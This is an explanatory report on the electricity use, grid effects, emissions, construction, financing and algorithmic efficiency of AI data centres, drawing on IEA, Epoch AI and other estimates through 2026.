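S&P Global, a financial data company, estimates that data centres used about 788 TWh in 2025, some 60% more than the IEA's figure. Our World in Data explains that S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh and accounts for half to two-thirds of the difference.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a difference in method. S&P starts with the capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it they use, and such estimates are very sensitive to that assumption. By the IEA's figures, the world had 114 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and used 48% of it on average. Assuming 60% instead would add about 115 TWh, which is close to the remaining gap.

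### Forecasts to 2030

The IEA builds its estimates from equipment, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed. It starts with the servers that manufacturers ship each year and estimates their average power:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

The IEA then adds storage and network equipment, and multiplies the result by a factor for cooling and other overheads. In 2025 the computing equipment used 352 TWh and the overheads 133 TWh. For later years, the IEA relies on the industry's projections of server shipments and makes different assumptions about demand, efficiency and shortages in each of four cases:

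| IEA case | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption and delays ("Headwinds") | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |
| Faster efficiency gains | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Base case | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Faster adoption ("Lift-Off") | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |

In the IEA's base case, data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. AI data centres would use 465 TWh of that, nearly as much as all other data centres combined. The IEA's cases differ little in 2030 because shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections limit what anyone can build by then.

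Other forecasters use different evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, looks at existing data centres and announced projects, then assumes how many of the projects developers will finish. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares EPRI's 2030 forecast for the United States, 383 to 793 TWh, with the IEA's base case of 426 TWh. Their figures for 2024 agree closely, so the forecasts differ almost entirely in how much growth they expect after that.

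Project announcements alone are a poor guide to future electricity use, because developers often apply for grid connections in several places when they plan to build only one data centre. By January 2026, large customers in Texas had requested more than 230 gigawatts of grid connections, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Mytton regards announcements as claims on future power and is sceptical of the highest forecasts.

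Data centres' demand for electricity has levelled off before. Koomey and Masanet note in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that it roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005 but grew little between 2010 and 2018, because operators became much more efficient. Mytton doubts that AI can repeat this, because much of the earlier gain came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms into large, efficient data centres, which AI developers already use.

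The IEA's base case for AI nevertheless looks low. It has AI data centres' electricity use growing by 25% a year, from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, which is half the growth rate of 2025. If 50% growth continued, they would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030. The IEA assumes that manufacturers will ship about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by then, but it cites analysts who think current production of high-bandwidth memory could support up to 25 gigawatts a year.

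Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Running at 70% of capacity, they would use about 610 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects AI to use worldwide. For the IEA to be right, shortages or weaker demand would have to slow growth much more than they did in 2025.

### Why a small share can strain one region

Data centres use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, more than a fifth in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Operators build near one another because they want good network connections, reliable power, skilled workers and customers close by. Even new AI sites partly follow this pattern. The IEA found that 19 of 21 very large ones in the United States were within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people.

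Spare electricity elsewhere is of little use to a region without power lines to bring it in. A two-gigawatt data centre using about 12 TWh a year would add only 0.04% to world electricity demand, but it would raise demand by more than a third in a country with Ireland's population of just over five million, if each person used the European average. Developers can build a data centre in one or two years, but major power lines and power stations usually take longer.

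Ritchie says that microwaves or kettles would also cause trouble if a handful of places had to power all the ones in the world. Some governments have therefore set limits. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked for 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to provide generating capacity alongside their sites.

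### Electricity prices

A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices. If the region is short of power, more expensive plants have to run and the utility has to build new plants and lines. If the region has spare capacity, the data centre's bills help cover the cost of existing plants and lines, so each unit of electricity can cost everyone less. This saving can be substantial, because building plants and networks makes up 40 to 60% of the total cost of an electricity system, according to the IEA.

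State-level evidence suggests that data centres haven't raised electricity prices much. In a 2025 study that Ostrovsky describes, researchers at Berkeley Lab found lower average retail prices in states where demand had grown. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. The IEA also found only a weak link between demand growth and prices across states and countries from 2019 to 2024.

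These comparisons can't show that data centres keep prices down. Developers may choose places where power is cheap and plentiful, and a state average can hide increases around a cluster of data centres. Most of the period was also before the largest AI sites opened.

More recent evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for much of the mid-Atlantic, including Virginia, and parts of the Midwest. Wholesale prices there were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. According to Ostrovsky, PJM's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, however.

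PJM also pays power stations to be available in future years. It sets the price in auctions that depend on forecasts of peak demand, and the price reached the legal maximum in the two most recent auctions. The monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key reason.

Critics reply that the problem is flawed forecasts rather than the electricity data centres actually use. PJM's forecasts may include speculative projects or count the same one twice, and PJM has lowered its near-term figures for 2026. Texas also has many data centres but no such auctions, and its prices rose only about as fast as the national average. In March 2026 traders there expected roughly flat prices through 2030. The IEA adds that auction prices also rose because PJM has been slow to connect new power stations and has changed how it counts gas plants.

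The criticism is fair as far as the cause goes, but PJM's customers must pay the auction price whether or not the data centres are built. Planned data centres can therefore raise bills before they use any power. Better forecasts would fix that part of the problem, but a real shortage would require new power plants and power lines.

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) tries to measure AI's effect on electricity prices and power cuts directly, by comparing areas near AI data centres with similar areas before and after companies released large models. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected part of PJM, and areas near the data centres had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 extra power cuts a year.

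The size of these effects is hard to believe. The study covers models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, and also finds that fossil-fuel plants near the data centres generated hundreds of gigawatt-hours more. Training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours, even though it used well over a thousand times as much computation as training GPT-3. The estimates may include other growth in the same places, such as ordinary cloud computing. The study also had confirmed training details for only four models and relied mainly on release dates.

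Who pays for new power plants and lines depends on regulators. From January 2027, Virginia will have a separate rate for very large users, with minimum charges and exit fees, so that other customers are less likely to pay for equipment that a data centre turns out not to need.

### Air pollution and emissions

The clearest local harm is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus 1 data centre. To avoid waiting for a grid connection, the company brought in gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. Turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory diseases. Ostrovsky reports that, in a 2025 analysis for *TIME*, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

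Traffic and industry also produce nitrogen dioxide, so a before-and-after comparison can't prove how much came from the turbines. The timing and location still make them a likely cause. The IEA describes a Tennessee project, evidently the same one, that installed more than 400 megawatts of turbines and cut back when it got a grid connection. Data centres that use grid power or are far from homes don't cause this problem.

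Data centres still produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies roughly 175 million now. If AI's share of these emissions matches its share of data centres' electricity, it causes about 55 million tonnes a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 150,000 tons, as much as about 10,000 Americans emit in a year.

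Emissions depend on the source of the power as well as the amount. Ostrovsky estimates that data centres get about 65% of their energy from nonrenewable sources, up from 60% in 2020 and slightly more than the US grid as a whole. This share is only a rough guide to emissions, because nonrenewable sources include nuclear power, which emits very little carbon.

Technology companies often buy enough renewable energy over a year to match all the electricity they use. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian point out that this doesn't make the supply clean at every hour. On a windless night, a gas plant may power a company's data centre, even if the company has paid for plenty of solar power during the day. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with low-emission power in every hour by 2030.

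AI could also affect emissions by changing how other industries use energy. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could save about 3,750 TWh of energy a year by 2035, three times what it expects data centres to use. Koomey and Masanet warn that AI could just as well increase energy use, for example by making oil and gas cheaper to extract, and that nobody can know the net effect in advance. Many of the energy-saving tools are small, specialised models, whereas most of the growth in AI's electricity use comes from large language models.

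## Building, powering and paying for data centres

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years but may wait five to ten for a grid connection. Companies that want power sooner therefore look for sites that already have it, or generate their own. In 2026 many of them found chips even harder to get than electricity, but running those chips still requires a building, cooling, power and funding.

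### What a site needs

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs 875 acres of land, a few thousand construction workers, around two years of building and $32 billion for construction and computing equipment.

Much of the work can happen at the same time, so when a site can open usually depends on the slowest item. Most of the durations in this table come from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

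| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Whole data centre, from the start of construction | 1–2 years |
| Equipping a finished building | about 5 months |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

The second row is an assumption that Epoch AI uses to date sites from satellite images. Epoch AI allows 150 days from when the roof is finished to when the first chips are working, so that workers can install the racks, cooling and network.

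Grid connections take so long because the grid operator must first study whether its network can carry the load, and then often has to build new lines or substations. A developer can order transformers before it has a site, but it can't skip the queue for a connection. A site that already has a large power connection is therefore worth far more than one without. Another Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation.

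Developers can get land quickly unless the neighbours object. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Lordstown has since banned further data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Developers can raise even tens of billions of dollars in less than a year.

### Colossus 2, from clearing to a gigawatt

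SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis shows how fast a company can build a data centre if it doesn't wait for grid power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the site's history from satellite images and SpaceX's filings. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Date | Stage | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing starts | 0 | 0 | – |
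| October 2025 | First 110,000 chips running | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Another 110,000 chips | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Another 220,000 chips | 946 MW | 1.1 million | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (forecast) | Third building finished | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million | $58.0 billion |

The first chips were running less than eight months after the clearing started, and the site was close to a gigawatt after 15 and a half months. An existing building of about a million square feet helped. Published figures for the site's present capacity range from 1.1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, partly because sources differ on the number of chips. Epoch AI's figure is based on 440,000 chips, while *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracking company Cleanview, gives roughly 550,000.

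In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power. Its electricity came from gas turbines on the grounds of an old power station in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. The company had 18 mobile turbines there in the summer of 2025, and Cleanview counted about 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026, with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts.

Mississippi's regulator lets trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law counts them as stationary, since they can't move under their own power. In April 2026 it joined the civil rights organisation NAACP and another environmental group in a lawsuit over the turbines. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

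The state has also approved 41 permanent turbines, after a review that xAI says took more than seven months. The company had taken about as long to start running chips at Colossus 2.

### How fast the largest sites grow

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder in August 2024 was a Google data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that capacity.

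The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for computing capacity. Computing per watt has therefore risen by about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 40% for chips. The match may be partly luck, because the computing trend rests on ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied their figures to allow for likely errors, it got growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

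The data centre with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. In November 2026 the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power, an estimated 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips do more 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Amazon's Trainium chips. The order by power could easily be wrong, since Epoch AI expects a fifth of the estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be off by a factor of more than 1.4.

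Epoch AI expected no site to greatly exceed Colossus 2's computing capacity before the second half of 2027. After that, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's slightly larger Hyperion should bring the capacity of the largest site back to its trend. Such a pause matters mainly to a developer planning a huge training run. Colossus 2 has only about a twentieth of the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so the world's total capacity can keep growing during the pause.

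### Denser racks and sudden swings

Designers pack AI chips closely together because short connections are faster and waste less energy. In 2020 a rack of Nvidia's chips drew about 13 kilowatts. A Blackwell rack draws about 130, and Nvidia has announced racks of 600 kilowatts for 2027. Each of those would be the size of a large refrigerator, weigh more than a pick-up truck, and draw as much power as 65 households at peak use.

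Delivering that much power through ordinary cables would take an enormous amount of copper. Power is voltage times current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed. The heat lost in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, so at half the current, a cable with a quarter of the copper loses no more than before. The industry is therefore moving from 400 volts to 800, and from alternating to direct current, which needs fewer conversions between the grid and the chip. Some of the necessary equipment has barely reached the market, and China supplies 99% of the refined gallium that goes into one type of power electronics.

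All the heat has to leave the building too. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which carries it outside. Some sites then cool the water by letting part of it evaporate in cooling towers. Others, including Colossus 2, use fans, which saves water but takes more equipment.

The chips also change their power use suddenly. In a training run, thousands of them calculate at once, then stop to exchange results, then start again. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half a data centre's rated power within a second. In one documented case, a block of training machines went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second.

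No generator can change its output fast enough to match these swings in demand. The type of gas turbine that many sites use can, once running, raise its output by half its capacity per minute, so a 50-megawatt turbine would need nearly a minute to supply the extra 24 megawatts. On a grid, the swings can disturb the voltage for other customers, and some grid operators have begun to limit how fast large users may change their demand.

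Batteries can fill the gap, and capacitors can handle changes that last only milliseconds. If the turbine's output rose steadily over that minute, the battery would have to supply only about 190 kilowatt-hours, roughly what three electric cars can store, but it would have to do so very quickly and repeatedly. Operators can also smooth demand with software that gives idle chips pointless calculations, though this wastes electricity.

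### Generating power on site

Developers had announced or started more than 100 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity for data centres' own use by early 2026, most of it in the United States. Generating power from gas on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it takes more turbines than would be needed just to meet the site's demand.

Data centres typically aim to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time, because of breakdowns and maintenance. If a one-gigawatt site had 20 turbines of 50 megawatts, each available 95% of the time and with independent outages, all 20 would be working only about 36% of the time. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. The extra turbines don't help if a single pipeline feeds all of them and it fails.

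Colossus 2 seems to have had little spare generating capacity. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other overheads can add 40% to IT power at such sites, so 946 megawatts of computing equipment could need about 1.3 gigawatts at peak. The turbines Cleanview had counted a month earlier had the same total capacity. SpaceX may have added more turbines since then, and its chips won't all run at full power on the hottest day, but it evidently put speed ahead of the usual standard of reliability.

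Spare turbines make on-site gas power expensive. Large industrial customers in Texas or Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines are available 85% of the time, and less with better turbines.

Developers accept this because their chips are worth much more than the power. A one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity uses about 6 terawatt-hours a year, so paying $200 instead of $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $860 million more a year. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at Colossus 1 and 2. At rates like that, the revenue from opening a month earlier could pay for about a year of electricity at $200 per megawatt-hour.

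Getting the turbines is the harder problem. American buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025, slightly over 40% of the world total, which implies world orders of around 130 gigawatts. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts a year. Only about a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centres, so they aren't the main cause of the shortage, but they face the same wait as other buyers. SpaceX avoided the wait by renting small mobile units and then agreeing to buy a set of them for about $2 billion.

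Turbine makers are expanding cautiously after years of weak orders, as chip manufacturers did. Siemens Energy plans to increase production from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to 30 by the end of the decade. The IEA tracked 50 gigawatts of on-site power projects by satellite and found that work on three-quarters of that capacity had not begun by February 2026. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. Because some of the turbines will be spares, this would meet 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

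Nuclear power will mostly come later still. Data centre companies have agreements or plans for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, none of which is likely to start before about 2030.

### Using less at peak times

Power systems have to be large enough to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that promised to cut its power use in those hours could connect without new power stations.

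*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much new demand the existing power system could serve. It compares hourly demand with past peaks in 22 regions that cover most of the United States. If new users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year, the system could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, although in practice the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, so in theory 76 gigawatts would be more than enough.

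Losing 0.25% of the computing would cost only about $19 million a year per gigawatt. At Colossus 2's prices, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year if it lasts five years.

Putting the idea into practice is much harder. The Duke study compared total supply with total demand and did not check whether the power lines to any particular site could carry the extra load, which is often the main obstacle. A grid operator also has to be certain that the data centre will cut its use when asked, because failure to do so could cause a blackout. This requires new contracts and rules, and the operator still has to study each connection.

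A developer can save its progress in a training run and pause it for two hours when power is cut, but people using a chatbot or an agent won't wait that long. To keep serving them, an operator could move their requests to another region with spare chips, or run the site from batteries, which suit cuts of a few hours. Diesel generators are less suitable, because American air pollution rules can limit a gigawatt-scale site to a few hours of diesel use a year.

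Some grid operators already connect customers sooner if they accept a "non-firm" connection, which the operator can cut back when power is short. Data centres had about 5 gigawatts of batteries in 2025, not counting their usual emergency backup, and the IEA expects 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2030. Flexible demand could therefore speed up many projects, but 76 gigawatts is an upper limit that is unlikely to be reached soon.

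### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place could spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each would need about 830 megawatts, roughly as much as the Abilene data centre in November 2026.

The distance between sites is a minor problem, because a signal crosses thousands of kilometres in a small fraction of the roughly four seconds that each update of Reflection AI's Beam model took. The amount of data is a bigger problem. If each site had its own copy of a 500-billion-parameter model and received two 16-bit numbers per parameter, it would take in 2 terabytes per update. Receiving that much within four seconds would require a connection of 4 terabits a second. A single pair of optical fibres can carry several times as much, so the link is feasible. But somebody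 has to build or rent it, and frontier models may be much larger.

More sites also mean more permits, more separate buildings and more links that can fail during a run, but they let a developer use smaller amounts of spare power wherever it finds them. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. So far they have had no need to do otherwise, because several single sites are already large enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Companies have linked separate campuses only for runs smaller than the largest ones.

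### Who pays

The largest cloud companies have paid for most of the building. Their capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Other totals for 2026 are somewhat lower, depending on their date and which companies they cover. Analysts raised their forecasts for the year from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

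These companies used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028.

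*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, an article from October 2026, reports that Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their operations generated. Amazon came close to doing so in the year to March. Its operations generated $148.5 billion, 30% more than a year before, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion.

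All five companies were still profitable in mid-2026, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life. But they still needed cash to pay for it. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The companies are also leasing more of what they use (FactSet, 2026).

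AI developers depend even more on outside money. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $17 billion. The commitments are spread over many years, and Anthropic is plainly counting on much faster growth.

### Is money the limit?

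Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argued that finance was unlikely to hold back the leading developers in the near term. Its evidence was Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue at the time, yet Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of borrowing for the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply.

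Anthropic didn't borrow this money itself. For the chips, the arrangement works like this:

1. Investors agree to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose.
2. That company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, in about 16 stages, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips can go to another user or a buyer. Broadcom, which helps to make them, then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

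The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no guarantee and get repaid last, wanted 8.5%. The buildings have similar backing. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting the buildings for Anthropic stops paying.

Together, the chips and buildings require about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt. The Information reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the full cost at up to $50 billion. The publication considers capital a tighter limit than chips. Using a similar cost per gigawatt, it estimates that meeting the 156 gigawatts of demand McKinsey forecasts for 2030 would cost close to $7 trillion.

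Epoch AI makes a good case that lenders would support a promising developer in early 2026, but the case is weaker for sums ten or twenty times as large. The lenders in the chip deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by 2028, and the chips alone would cost about $700 billion at the first deal's price. Guarantees also protect lenders less than they seem to, because much of Broadcom's and Google's growth comes from AI, and a slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably hurt them too.

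Developers have to guess demand because they must order capacity a year or two before they need it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), says that tiny changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes over that time. A company growing 10% a month would be 5.6 times as large after 18 months, and one growing 15% a month would be 12.4 times as large. A company that ordered for 15% growth but grew at 10% would have to pay for more than twice the capacity it could use.

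Ordering too little is also expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on the cost of short-term computing contracts.

**Ageing chips.** Buildings last for decades, but chips lose value quickly. If computing per dollar improves by 32 to 49% a year, the same money buys 2.3 to 3.3 times as much computing after three years, so a three-year-old chip should sell for at most 30 to 43% of its original price. A company that spreads the cost evenly over six years would still value the chip at 50% of that price in its accounts. Dubach warns in *AI Capex Arms Race* that chips may lose their usefulness faster than such schedules assume.

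A shortage, by contrast, can keep older chips valuable. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus 1, which opened in 2024. But if a developer ran out of money, weak demand would probably be the cause, and it would also lower the chips' resale prices. Lenders without a guarantee would then recover much less.

**Disappointing revenue.** Dubach also puts direct AI revenue at roughly $50 billion to $100 billion a year, about 15% of spending on AI infrastructure. That estimate looks out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Comparing a single year's revenue and spending is also a little unfair, because equipment bought this year should bring in money for several years. Revenue must still grow much more to repay what the industry has already committed.

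In the forecasts that Vanguard collected, spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays close to that until 2030. Companies' annual purchases of new computing would then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, perhaps 30 to 50% a year instead of the recent 2.5-fold. Investors could cause this slowdown without a crash by lending no more each year than the year before. But forecasts for 2026 rose by half in six months, so a prediction of flat spending three years from now deserves little confidence.

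## How far better software reduces the need for hardware

A developer that can't get more chips can try to improve its software to do more with the ones it has. By most estimates, better software cuts the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of two to ten every year, and the cost of running such a model falls about as fast. The industry still buys more computing each year because developers and users have put the savings into bigger models and longer tasks.

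### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a gain in efficiency works like a larger stock of chips. If a new method needs half the computation for the same result, each chip can do the work of two.

Researchers measure software progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much computation it takes to reach that level over time. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, with 1/44 of the computation. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times better.

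Language models are harder to compare because developers tend to change the size, the data and the design all at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated these effects statistically. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news articles. They started from a scaling law for the loss:

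loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and token count for more, so that the "effective" N and D grow by a fixed percentage every year even if the actual numbers stay the same. They then estimated the growth rates that best fitted the 231 models.

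The 2024 study estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. With updated data the interval is wider, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, now calls one objection to that study potentially devastating. The study's method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false, and correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

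Over nine years, the trend implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times as much computation. The computation developers used grew about a million-fold, so hardware still contributed more. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a 22,000-fold gain in the data.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the improvements behind that 22,000-fold figure. They took a small modern transformer, removed its newer features one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the transformer arrived in 2017, cut the computation needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so some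 of the improvements evidently overlap. Published estimates for untested features, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. At 10^15 FLOP, it was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP about 26 times. If the loss falls as C^−a for an LSTM trained with C operations and as C^−b for a transformer, with b larger than a, then the LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(b/a) to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^(b/a − 1). The two measurements imply that this exponent is about 0.4, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by roughly 2.5.

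Extended to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the results look like this:

- Switching from LSTMs to early transformers saved 352-fold.
- Balancing parameters and training text in the way Chinchilla did saved 3.7-fold.
- All other improvements together saved 2.6-fold.

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The earlier estimate is still 6.5 times larger, and better data may explain some of the gap.

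If this account is right, small developers have gained much less from software than large ones. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. Past gains are also a poor guide to future ones, because the switch from LSTMs to transformers can't be repeated. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models seems to become 63% more efficient a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

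The weak point of the 352-fold figure is that it extrapolates across five powers of ten from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 FLOP. Nobody is likely to pay to train an LSTM large enough to check it.

### Newer estimates

Estimates that include recent models differ by more than a factor of ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined three estimates for training with one for inference. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) held the size of the model and its data fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimated how little compute later developers could use to match abilities that others had already reached.

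| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | fixed model size and data | 1.6-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023, compared with LSTMs | 2.1-fold | – |
| Tadepalli | four estimates pooled | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess in early 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
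| MIRI | matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | – |

Besides algorithms, the high estimates include some of the gains from reinforcement learning and from better training data, which Ho thinks may be the larger part. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The differences in their designs can't explain a gain anywhere near that large.

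Some of the data comes from bigger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the large model, so distillation saves much less computation overall than it saves the developer of the small model.

DeepSeek-V3 was better than Llama 3, the next best open model, but took only a tenth of the computation to train, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Three techniques contributed: a compressed cache, an improved mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

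Differences between developers can be larger still. Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. They also found that methods shared across the industry had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold, while the computation used for the leading models had grown nearly 5,000-fold.

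A threefold yearly gain in software efficiency is a cautious estimate for training, and tenfold is plausible if better data is included. At the threefold rate, if a training run takes 100,000 H100s for 165 days, a run two years later could produce a model with the same abilities using about 11,000 H100s for the same period.

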